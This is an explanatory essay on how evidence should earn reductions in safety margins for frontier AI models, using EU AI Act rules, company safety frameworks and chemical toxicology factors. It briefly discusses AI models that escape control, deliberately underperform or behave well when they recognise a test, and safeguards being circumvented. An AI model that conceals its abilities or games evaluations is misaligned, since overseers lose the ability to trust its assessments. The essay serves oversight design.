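# Which Evidence Should Earn a Reduction in AI Catastrophic-Risk Safety Margins

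## What a safety margin is and why it starts wide

A safety margin is the extra caution that a decision-maker adds to a limit on risk because the estimate of that risk may be wrong. Civil engineers use one when they design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect. In artificial intelligence, safety margins apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a few companies train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its strictest class once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, assumes that the strictest duties will fall on 5 to 15 companies, but warns that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

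The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that these companies must address, including cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, manipulation, and damage to fundamental rights. Margins matter most where a single mistake could cause very large harm that is hard to undo. A model might help someone without expert training make a biological or chemical weapon, or find and exploit software flaws well enough to take down hospitals or power grids. It might also act against its developer's intentions and evade people's attempts to stop it, which is called "loss of control".

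### The rule

A safety margin is measured from a tolerance limit, the highest level of catastrophic risk that a decision-maker will accept. Older industries write down their limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

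Call the limit L and the developer's best estimate of the risk R. The simplest rule with a margin M is to accept the model only if

R × M ≤ L.

A margin of 1 means using the risk estimate as it is, while a margin of 10 means acting as though the true risk could be ten times the estimate.

Suppose a reviewer (the board, regulator or other body that decides) will tolerate at most a 1-in-100,000 chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe, and the developer (the company that trains the model) estimates the chance at 1 in 500,000. These numbers are invented for illustration. A safety margin of 10 multiplies the estimate by 10, to 1 in 50,000, which is above the limit, so the reviewer rejects the model. With a margin of 5, the result is exactly 1 in 100,000, and the model passes.

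The model is the same in both cases, and only the reviewer's trust in the estimate differs. So the developer can get approval in two ways. It can lower the risk, for example with a better filter that brings the estimate down to 1 in a million, which passes even with a margin of 10. Or it can show that the existing estimate deserves more trust and ask for a smaller margin.

A third way is to move L, the limit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, counts it in favour of releasing a model if rival models already on the market are as capable and less well protected. Ziosi and colleagues warn that measuring risk against a shifting baseline like this can let the total risk climb while each step looks small. To judge whether evidence has earned a smaller margin, a reviewer has to keep the limit fixed.

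Most AI companies have no L in the aviation sense. As Ziosi and colleagues describe, these companies instead use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which certain precautions start, as a proxy for risk. The margin rule still applies loosely. If a score of 60 on some test marks the dangerous level (another invented number), a margin of 1.5 puts the alarm at 40. But a test score isn't a probability, so a model that scores 40 is not two-thirds as dangerous as one that scores 60, and progress from 40 to 60 may take one month or two years.

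### Margins in practice

The margins that AI companies keep resemble engineering habits more than multiplication. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level the "safety buffer". If progress is too fast for this buffer, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

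The buffer has to be larger when tests are less frequent. If, again using illustrative figures, scores rise by 3 points a month, the dangerous level is 60 and tests come every four months, the alarm has to be set at 48 or lower. Otherwise a model could pass one test and reach the dangerous level before the next. With tests every two months, the alarm could be set at 54. These settings allow only for growth between tests, not for a test that understates the model's ability. Fixed testing points are therefore a kind of margin too. The European chapter commits signatories to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access.

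Google's framework also allows a small margin reduction. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may respond by resetting the alert threshold. The framework does not specify how large the buffer is or what evidence would justify a reset. Google makes the judgement itself, with internal and external experts "as needed".

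Developers can also add margin by applying safeguards before anyone has confirmed the danger. Google DeepMind (2025) described doing this as part of its standard model development. The April 2026 framework added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that would be significant but not severe. A filter that the risk estimate already requires is ordinary mitigation, and a reviewer who also counts it as margin will overestimate the margin.

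Restricting access works in a similar way, because with fewer users, an error in the estimate has fewer chances to matter. The European Commission text gives the examples of admitting only vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results arrive, and withholding the model's parameters, the numbers that would let anyone run it without the developer. A restricted release doesn't necessarily need less study. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that special-access programmes can materially change a model's biological risk, and that developers have evaluated them less consistently than ordinary releases.

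Some safety margins are built into the measurement, where an outsider can easily miss them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI scored the refusal as a success, treating the model as able but unwilling. This raises the capability estimate, which is the cautious direction. Reviewers who don't know about this scoring may add a second margin for the same doubt. To judge whether the scoring mattered, they also need to know how often the model refused.

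### The European requirement

The clearest legal text on margins is Measure 4.1 of the same European chapter, which forms part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign must set criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then apply those criteria with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and that allows for limits, changes and uncertainty in three places:

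- the sources of risk, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessments, for instance if testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the mitigations, for instance if someone circumvents a safeguard or switches it off.

The measure gives no number for the margin and no method for calculating one. It could hardly prescribe a multiplier, since the chapter lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be multiplied. But it does separate the uncertainty by source, which gives a reviewer most of what they need to assign a number to each part.

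Other measures help enforce this one. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. The developer picks its own margins, but under Measure 7.2 it must defend them and report their details to the EU's AI Office, together with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding.

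Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act obligations behind it are binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who don't sign must show compliance by other means. For those who sign, enforcement focuses on whether they follow the Code.

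Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, require mitigations, fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that technical talks with developers remain its first choice. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

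### Why start wide

M must be wider than the remaining doubt alone would require, because the reviewer can't see everything the developer sees. The developer knows how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, which tests they dropped, and which results worried them. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office depends on developers even to learn where the important judgement calls are, because the Code lets developers decide what is worth disclosing.

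Contract law has a device for this situation, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner named the penalty default in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract doesn't cover some point, courts usually fill the gap with what the parties would probably have agreed. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party would dislike, so that this party has a reason to reveal what it knows. Their best-known example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits that the carrier had no reason to foresee. A miller with a lot at stake therefore does well to say so before handing over the shaft, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

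The default margin, which applies when a developer has offered no adequate evidence, can work in the same way. Suppose a fully informed reviewer would set a margin of 3 for one developer, Ash, and 15 for another, Birch (the numbers are illustrative). If the default is 8, Ash discloses its evidence and gets 3, but Birch withholds its evidence and gets 8, about half the margin its model should have. A default in the middle therefore rewards the developer with the worse evidence for withholding it. If the default is 20, both developers disclose, because 15 is still better for Birch than 20.

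The argument is more limited for AI than for most contract cases, because an AI developer may not know how dangerous its model is, whereas the miller knows what an idle mill costs. A penalty default gives the developer a reason to disclose what it knows and to find out more, but it can't produce knowledge that nobody yet knows how to get. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who will naturally present the favourable results first.

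A second reason to start with a wide margin would hold even if developers hid nothing. A margin that is too wide delays a useful model, but one that is too narrow may lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, and that this may not be possible with AI if the first serious accident is global or permanent.

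### The case against a wide default

Delay also harms people, because keeping a model off the market for six months means that doctors, researchers and the people defending computer networks do without it for that time. Google makes a version of this argument about security. Its framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because Google thinks the harm stricter protection would do to innovation is probably not warranted.

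The other worry is that companies will ignore a default they find unreasonable, and there is some evidence for this. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. These scores measure written promises, so actual practice may be better or worse. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out the margins that regulatory documents require. If companies already skip a margin whose size they can choose, a large compulsory one could lead them to comply only on paper.

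A wide default delays a developer only until it produces evidence good enough to reduce the margin, so a developer who already has such evidence loses little time. But if no test could ever satisfy the reviewer, the default is a ban, and a developer gains nothing by disclosing. Widening the default also stops helping beyond a certain point. In the example, a default of 20 was enough to get Birch to disclose, and a default of 200 would reveal no more information while giving both companies a much stronger reason to evade the rule. The reviewer should set the default somewhat above the margin that the worst-placed serious applicant could earn, guessing that margin at first and correcting it as applications come in.

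A smaller required margin would not obviously make companies that ignore the rule more likely to comply. Compliance depends more on whether someone can see the margin and act on it. In Europe, at least, the reporting duty in Measure 7.2 makes the margin visible and the AI Office has the power to act, though it prefers to begin with talks and may take a while to impose a fine.

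## Dividing the margin into parts that evidence can replace

A reviewer who receives a request for a smaller margin should start by listing the uncertainties that the margin covers and giving each one its own share. From a month of failed attacks on a model's filters, the reviewer learns something about the filters but nothing about whether the capability tests missed an ability. If the margin is a single number, say 30, the developer can present the attack results and ask for 15, and the reviewer has no principled way to answer. But suppose the reviewer has recorded that doubts about safeguards account for a factor of 2 within the 30. Then 15 is what perfect evidence about safeguards would justify, and a month of failed attacks is less than perfect. (These numbers are illustrations.)

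### The factor of 100 in chemical safety

Toxicologists have split a safety factor in this way since the 1990s. To set a safe daily intake for a food additive or a pesticide, they usually take the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals and divide it by 100. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace the number to two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who chose it arbitrarily. Regulators later treated it as 10 × 10. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other allows for some people being more sensitive than others. Regulators can also apply further factors, such as the American tenfold factor for children.

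A factor of 10 is still too coarse for most data. If researchers measure how fast rats and humans excrete a chemical, they learn about only part of the difference between the species. The World Health Organization's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005) therefore divides each factor of 10 into one part for how much of the chemical reaches the organ it harms (toxicokinetics) and another for how strongly the organ reacts (toxicodynamics).

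| Source of uncertainty | Amount reaching the organ | Reaction of the organ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| From animals to humans | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Differences among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The 4.0 reflects a roughly fourfold difference between rats and humans in the heart output and blood flows that govern how fast a body clears a chemical. The 3.16 is the square root of 10. Experts chose this even split because they thought they had too little data to justify an uneven one.

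When good data exist for one of the four parts, assessors calculate a new value for that part, which can be lower or higher than the default, and leave the other three at their defaults. The World Health Organization asks for less proof when the change is towards caution. For example, assessors normally have to know whether the chemical itself or one of its breakdown products causes the harm before they replace the default of 4.0. If the data point to a value above 4.0, they should consider using it even if they don't know which one is responsible.

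Reducing the factor for one kind of harm can also mean that another kind determines the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical starts to damage the kidneys just above 10 milligrams a day and the liver just above 20. With a factor of 100 for both, the limits are 0.1 for the kidneys and 0.2 for the liver, so the permitted intake is 0.1. If new data cut the kidney factor to 25, the kidney limit rises to 0.4, but the permitted intake only doubles because the liver limit is still 0.2. Similarly, a developer whose evidence shrinks the margin for biological weapons may find that the margin for cyberattacks now delays the release.

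### Boron

The US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment *Boron and Compounds* (1989, revised 2004) gives a real example with all its numbers. In rats, the most sensitive sign of harm was low fetal weight. The agency started from a dose of 10.3 milligrams of boron per kilogram of body weight per day, a cautious estimate of the dose that lowers fetal weight by 5%. Dividing that dose by a factor of 100 would have given a limit of about 0.10 milligrams per kilogram per day.

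The body doesn't break boron down, and almost all of it leaves in the urine, so the agency could use kidney function to work out how much stays in the blood. Pregnant rats weighing 0.303 kg cleared 1.00 millilitre of blood per minute, and pregnant women weighing 67.6 kg cleared 66.1. Per kilogram, the rats cleared about 3.4 times as much. After a small correction for absorption, the agency set this part of the margin at 3.3.

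For differences among people, it compared the average filtering rate of the kidneys in healthy pregnancies with a rate three standard deviations lower. Three studies gave an average ratio of 1.93, which the agency rounded up to 2.0. It had no adequate data on how strongly the fetus reacts, in either species, so both of those parts stayed at 3.16. The total was

3.3 × 3.16 × 2.0 × 3.16 ≈ 66.

Dividing 10.3 by 66 gives 0.16, which the agency published as 0.2. Rounding alone thus lowered the effective factor from 66 to about 52.

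The agency used a default of 3.16 for every part, whereas the international split assigns 4.0 and 2.5 to the animal-to-human step. Against the agency's default, the rat data slightly raised the factor, and the whole reduction came from the data on women's kidneys. Under the international split, the same measurements would have given 3.3 × 2.5 × 2.0 × 3.16, or about 52 before rounding. How a reviewer divides the default therefore affects how much a given piece of evidence changes the margin, and a developer who can influence the division will want large shares for the parts it can already document.

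Dividing a margin can also drop an uncertainty. When an international expert committee discussed the factor of 100 in 1957, it intended the factor to cover possible interactions between additives as well. By the early 1980s regulators had recast it as 10 × 10, with no share for interactions, though the total was still 100. Martin and colleagues point out that pesticide experts justified leaving mixtures out by saying that the problem was complex and the data were scarce, although nobody had shown that the danger was small.

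### The components of an AI margin

The EU Code's division into risk sources, assessments and mitigations is a start, but doubt about assessments needs to be split into three, making five components in total. Different evidence is relevant when a tester didn't try hard enough, when a model held back and when nobody thought to test for a danger.

| Component | What it covers | Evidence that bears on it | Reach of that evidence today |
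|---|---|---|---|
| Later capability gains | New tools, techniques, computing time or training that make the model more capable after the assessment | Repeat tests after release; records of how much earlier models improved | Partial. Not reached: gains from techniques that nobody has invented |
| Under-elicitation | Ability that existing methods could have drawn out, but the testers did not | Retests by other teams with more time, better tools and further training of the model | Good if those teams have full access, otherwise partial |
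| Concealment by the model | A model that underperforms on purpose, or behaves well because it recognises a test | Further training on the tested task; interpretability (reading the model's internal computations); alignment audits (searches for hidden goals) | Slight. These methods can expose concealment, but a model that conceals successfully also gets a clean result |
| Missing threat scenarios | Routes to catastrophe that the assessment left out | Incident and near-miss reports; reviews by outside experts | Not reached. New scenarios lengthen the list, but no evidence shows that the list is complete |
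| Safeguard failure | People who get around a safeguard, switch it off or steal the model | Attacks by independent experts; monitoring after release | Partial. Not reached: attacks that nobody has tried |

Missing threat scenarios are the AI counterpart of the forgotten mixtures. The margin should include a component for them, though reviewers will be tempted to drop it because no developer can submit evidence that removes it entirely. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't even systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer that starts doing so can earn some reduction, because each listed scenario becomes part of the risk estimate, where the reviewer can examine it. The rest of the component should keep its default value.

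The components need firm boundaries. If someone discovers a better way of prompting a model six months after release, a careless reviewer could count the extra ability both as a later gain and as under-elicitation. The table prevents this by limiting under-elicitation to what testers could have achieved with the methods available when they tested. The World Health Organization has the same problem with computer models that follow a chemical through the body into an organ, because these models cover some of the organ's reaction as well as the amount of chemical that reaches it. When data for one component also cover part of another, the WHO reconsiders the default for the other component. A reviewer should do the same when, for example, a team has trained a model intensively on a dangerous task, because that training addresses both poor testing and deliberate underperformance.

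Which components matter most depends on what the developer claims. If it claims that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, most of the margin should cover under-elicitation and concealment. If it concedes that the model can help and relies on filters to prevent this, most of the margin should cover safeguard failure, and further evidence about elicitation justifies almost no reduction. A developer that makes both arguments needs evidence for both.

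### Combining the components

Suppose a reviewer assigns a factor of 3 to later capability gains, 5 to under-elicitation and 2 to safeguard failure. The numbers are invented, and the example omits the other two components to keep the arithmetic short. Multiplying the factors gives a margin of 30. The developer then brings in an outside team, which spends months trying to elicit more capability and finds little, so the reviewer cuts the 5 to 1.5 and the margin falls to 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9. The reviewer doesn't cut the 5 to 1 because the outside team may have missed something too. Even a cut to 1 would leave a margin of 6, because the team didn't test for later capability gains or safeguard failure.

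Multiplying the parts of the margin together covers the case in which the model gains a lot of capability after release, the testers missed a lot, and the safeguards fail badly, all at once. If these three errors are independent, that combination is rare, and a smaller margin gives the same protection.

The calculation treats each error as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. This suits errors that multiply. Let each error have a median of 1, so that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and let each factor mark the same upper percentile, for instance the 95th. A factor of 3 then means that in only 1 case in 20 is the true value more than three times the estimate. For independent errors, the spreads on the logarithmic scale combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, by adding their squares:

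M = exp √[(ln 3)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)²] = exp √(1.21 + 2.59 + 0.48) ≈ 7.9.

The choice of percentile cancels out if it is the same throughout. Replacing the factor of 5 with 1.5 lowers the middle term from 2.59 to 0.16 and M to about 3.9. If the original factors are 95th percentiles, their product of 30 would be too small in only about 3 cases in 1,000, a much stricter standard than the 1 in 20 the reviewer chose for each part.

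But independence is a strong assumption for AI. The same staff, working to the same deadline, often test both the capabilities and the safeguards. A new prompting technique may draw out hidden ability and also defeat a filter. A model that recognises tests may mislead every team that examines it. When errors share causes like these, a bad surprise in one component makes bad surprises in the others more likely, so the combination is less rare than independence implies. Each pair of components then adds a term to the sum under the root, equal to twice their correlation times the product of their logarithms. If every correlation is 1, the sum becomes (ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 2)², and the result is plain multiplication again.

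| Correlation between the errors (logarithmic scale) | Margin before the evidence | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 6.2 |
| 1 (they rise and fall together) | 30 | 9 |

These differences can decide a case. The developer in the earlier example, with an estimated risk of 1 in 500,000 and a limit of 1 in 100,000, needs a margin of 5 or less. After the outside team's work, it passes if the errors are independent and fails if their correlation is 0.5 or 1. The reviewer should multiply unless the developer can show that the errors have separate causes, and should use the same method before and after the evidence arrives. If the reviewer multiplies before and assumes independence after, the margin falls nearly eightfold, from 30 to 3.9. The evidence accounts for a factor of 2 under independence or 3.3 under multiplication, and the rest comes from switching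 formulas.

The median of 1 is also generous, because poor testing makes a model look weaker than it is far more often than it makes it look stronger. If the typical shortfall in elicitation is a factor of 2 and the upper percentile stays at 5, the independent margin before the evidence rises from 7.9 to 9.8.

Toxicologists disagree about the same shortcut. Gaylor and Kodell (2000), in *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, assumed independent lognormal factors and proposed a "Rule of 3s": 33 for a single source of uncertainty, 100 for two, 300 for three and 900 for four. Multiplying 33 by itself would give nearly 1,100 for two sources. But the result depends heavily on the distributions analysts choose. Martin and colleagues compared several such calculations for rodent data and found that the traditional factor of 100 would be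 too small for anywhere from under 5% to nearly 40% of chemicals. Cooke (2010), in *Conundrums with Uncertainty Factors*, objects more fundamentally to the assumptions behind these calculations, such as that the step from animals to humans is the same for short and long exposures. Combined with independence, such assumptions imply an exact mathematical relationship between response rates that has zero probability of holding. An AI developer needs a very good reason to rely on this method if it is so fragile even for chemicals, where researchers have measured hundreds of ratios.

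### The missing dose-response data

The chemical precedent is strong because toxicologists can test animals at several doses, record what happens at each, and compare species across hundreds of substances. Nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, or a set of models for which both the estimated and the true risk are known. A critic can fairly ask what evidence supports a factor of 5 for under-elicitation.

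Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, ran into this difficulty when they tried to quantify the thresholds that AI companies use. For cyberattacks, they multiplied the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. Their best-supported input was the yearly cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion, and even this had a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose illustrative values for the attack volumes, the success rates and the effect of access restrictions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

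So a reviewer has no basis for claiming that an AI margin covers 95% of cases. Not knowing the distribution is also a reason to set a larger default. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, makes this point for chemicals. When assessors are unsure of the spread, they need a larger factor to cover the same share of cases.

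The objection is weaker against the division into components. Toxicologists used the factor of 100 for decades before they had good data on it, and the sub-factors were chosen in large part for convenience. According to Martin and colleagues, Andrew Renwick, the toxicologist who first proposed them, conceded that his data could support a factor of 10 for the 4.0 part alone. He chose values that multiplied back to 100 so that regulators wouldn't have to reassess every chemical. The division was still useful because it showed researchers which measurements were worth making.

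Some AI components could be based on real data in the same way. When a second team retests a model, the gap between the two results measures under-elicitation, and a few dozen such gaps would show whether 5 is a reasonable default. Repeat tests of released models would do the same for later gains. The European Commission's safety chapter also has developers estimate when they will reach the next risk tier, so a reviewer can learn over time how far off those forecasts tend to be. All of these would measure errors in test scores or dates, which a reviewer would still have to translate into risk. There may never be comparable measurements for concealment and missing scenarios, because the worst cases go undetected.

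A reviewer who distrusts all such factors can still divide the margin in whatever units the developer uses. For example, an alarm threshold might sit 20 points below the dangerous score on some test, with 12 points to cover growth between tests and 8 to cover under-elicitation (these figures are also invented). Excellent evidence on elicitation could raise the alarm threshold by at most 8 points. To recover any of the other 12, the developer would have to test more often or show that scores are rising more slowly than assumed.

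## Setting the standard of proof before the evidence arrives

In the earlier example, the reviewer cut the factor for under-elicitation from 5 to 1.5 after an outside team had spent months on the model and found little. A critic could ask why 1.5 and not 3, or why a few months were long enough. If the reviewer answers only after seeing the results, the answers will tend to suit the results. So before any testing starts, the reviewer should write down what the developer has to show and how much each component of the margin would shrink if the developer shows it.

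A developer who can choose which test results to submit can make a dangerous model look safe without falsifying anything. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the developer runs five independent tests and submits only the best result. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The reviewer sees one passed test and can't tell whether the developer ran one test or five. If developers have to register their tests before running them, the reviewer knows to expect five results.

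Reviewers can change the standard too, often without noticing. A board that has promised investors a spring release may decide that a borderline result is good enough. A regulator who distrusts the company may ask for another study each time the last one finds no problem, and the default margin then amounts to a ban for the developer.

Fixing a standard in advance is hard, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. The first version of this voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, from 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that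 the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

Other changes came close to when the standard would matter. In May 2025, Anthropic first switched on its "ASL-3" protections (a package of filters, access controls and security measures). That same month, it narrowed the security part so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. It rewrote its threshold for AI that automates AI research in February 2026, then revised it in April and July. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

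Some of these reasons are good. A test chosen in 2023 would reveal little about a model from late 2026. But when a company changes a standard just as it is about to apply, outsiders can't tell whether the change corrects a flaw or just suits the company. The reviewer can avoid most of this problem by setting in advance the terms that don't become outdated: how often a dangerous model may pass, who decides, and what happens after a failure. The developer can then replace an old test with a better one if it shows that the new test meets the same requirement. If the standard proves too strict, the reviewer can relax it for the next request but still judge the pending one under the old terms.

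### Two standards from chemical regulation

Congress wrote the standard of proof for the American tenfold children's factor into law. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set pesticide limits with "reasonable certainty that no harm will result to infants and children". *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) explains that the agency must add a further factor of 10 to cover gaps in the data and harm before or after birth. It may use a different factor only if "reliable data" show that it would be safe for children.

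Exceptions to the tenfold children's factor have become the norm. Naidenko, of the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, reviewed 59 pesticide assessments that the EPA published between 2011 and 2019. For the 47 pesticides that were not organophosphates, an older class of insecticides that attack the nervous system, the agency applied an extra children's factor in 13% of short-term dietary exposure scenarios and 12% of long-term ones. Only 5 of the 47 received the full factor of 10. Ahmad's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health* summarises a larger count by Watnick and Beaumont, which covers more than 700 decisions on permitted residues between 2006 and 2024. The EPA applied the tenfold factor in 15% of them and used a smaller factor or none in the rest. It often cut the factor when it updated an older limit, and when opponents sued, the courts mostly deferred to the agency.

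EPA first reduced and then removed the extra safety factor for pyrethroids, a group of insecticides. According to its *Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethrins and Pyrethroids*, the agency lowered the factor from 10 to 3 after reviewing the literature. It kept the 3 because children's bodies might absorb and clear these chemicals differently from adults'. In its *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids*, the agency reviewed new data and concluded that a factor of 1, meaning no extra margin, would still protect children. National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* adds that the new evidence included a peer-reviewed computer model of how the chemicals move through the body. CAPHRA, a group of pyrethroid manufacturers, had submitted the model in 2018.

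The procedure was sound in that the EPA judged how the body handles the chemical separately from how the body reacts to it. The new research covered both, as the National Law Review reports, and the agency kept the factor for the reaction at 1 while cutting the factor for handling from 3 to 1. But the companies that stood to gain from the cut had supplied important evidence for it.

Critics think the EPA has abandoned its own standard. *Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA* reports that the agency promised in early guidance to lean towards applying the children's factor whenever scientists were unsure that it was needed. The EPA explains that it often addresses the same concern in other ways. Its *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* describes basing the limit directly on harm seen in young animals, or adding an ordinary factor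 for missing studies, and keeping the children's factor for concerns that these steps can't address.

If the EPA is right, 15% could be a sensible rate, since applying the factor more often would count some doubts twice. The rate alone can't show whether the EPA is right, because either a lax standard or a well-studied set of chemicals would lead to frequent departures. It would help to know, for each departure, which doubt the agency considered resolved, which data resolved it, and whether later studies agreed. An AI reviewer who records this from the first request will be able to answer this criticism.

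The US National Research Council proposed a different standard in *Science and Decisions* (2009), a report on how the EPA assesses risk. It recommended that the agency replace a default assumption only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default. Reliable data may fall short of this. Suppose a model scores low on a careful test of its knowledge of biological weapons, and another team would get the same score. If a model that was hiding its ability would score just as low, the result is no reason to think the model is weak rather than hiding its ability, and the margin for concealment should stay where it is.

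The council's standard also determines where the reviewer starts. Under the EPA's 2005 guidelines on cancer risk, assessors start with all the available data and use a default only if a gap remains. Assessors who work in this order can usually find something to fill the gap. If they start with the default instead, they keep it until an alternative is shown to be better.

But "clearly" is still subjective. The council knew this and asked the EPA to specify how much evidence would be enough. A reviewer of AI models can partly do this with a number.

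### How much a passed test proves

Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Let a be the chance that a safe model passes and b the chance that a dangerous one does. The model is safe and passes with probability (1 − p) × a, and it is dangerous and passes with probability p × b. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the odds that a model which has passed is safe:

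odds of safety after a pass = (1 − p)/p × a/b.

The likelihood ratio, a/b, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the test was expensive.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, and that safe models pass 90% of the time and dangerous models pass 30% of the time. The odds of safety start at 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so a pass raises the odds to 12 to 1, which leaves a 1-in-13 chance of danger, or 7.7%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 60 of those pass, while 800 are safe and 720 of those pass, so 60 of the 780 that pass are dangerous.

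Next, suppose the developer improves the test so that every safe model passes. The chance of danger after a pass falls only from 7.7% to 7.0%. A change in how often dangerous models pass has a much larger effect:

| Dangerous models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 30% | 3 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 18 | 1.4% |

When a developer reports that its model passed a test, the reviewer has to ask how often dangerous models pass it too. To find out, someone has to run the test on models already known to be dangerous.

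The formula also shows how much selective reporting weakens evidence. A safe model almost always passes at least one of five tests, and a dangerous one does so 83% of the time in the earlier example. A pass on the best of five tests therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 17%.

A failed test is also evidence. In the main example, safe models fail 10% of the time and dangerous ones 70%, so a failure raises the chance of danger from 20% to 64%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the estimates after a pass and after a failure must average out to the original 20%, because a reviewer who expected the test to lower the estimate on average should have lowered it already. So a pass can't justify a smaller margin unless a failure would have justified a larger one. If the developer plans to rerun a failed test until the model passes,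 the eventual pass is very weak evidence of safety.

To set the standard in advance, the reviewer can work backwards from the chance of danger at which a cut becomes acceptable. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Say that cutting the margin for a dangerous model would be 49 times as bad as refusing to cut it for a safe one (another invented figure). Cutting is then the better choice only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 50, or 2%. The odds of safety have to reach 49 to 1, and the evidence needed to get there depends on the starting point:

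| Chance of danger before the test | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 2% | Highest acceptable pass rate for dangerous models, if safe ones pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 35% |
| 20% | 12 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 49 | 1.8% |

The reviewer can publish a row of this table before the developer has run any tests. For the middle row, the standard would be a test that at most 7.3% of dangerous models pass. The test in the example doesn't meet that standard, because 30% of dangerous models pass it.

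Developers and reviewers will disagree most about how likely the model is to be dangerous before any testing. A developer who puts the chance at 5% would accept that same test as proof, while a reviewer who puts it at 50% would want a test nearly twenty times as strict. No test result can resolve this disagreement, so the reviewer should write down a starting probability, with reasons, before either side sees the result and has a motive to adjust it.

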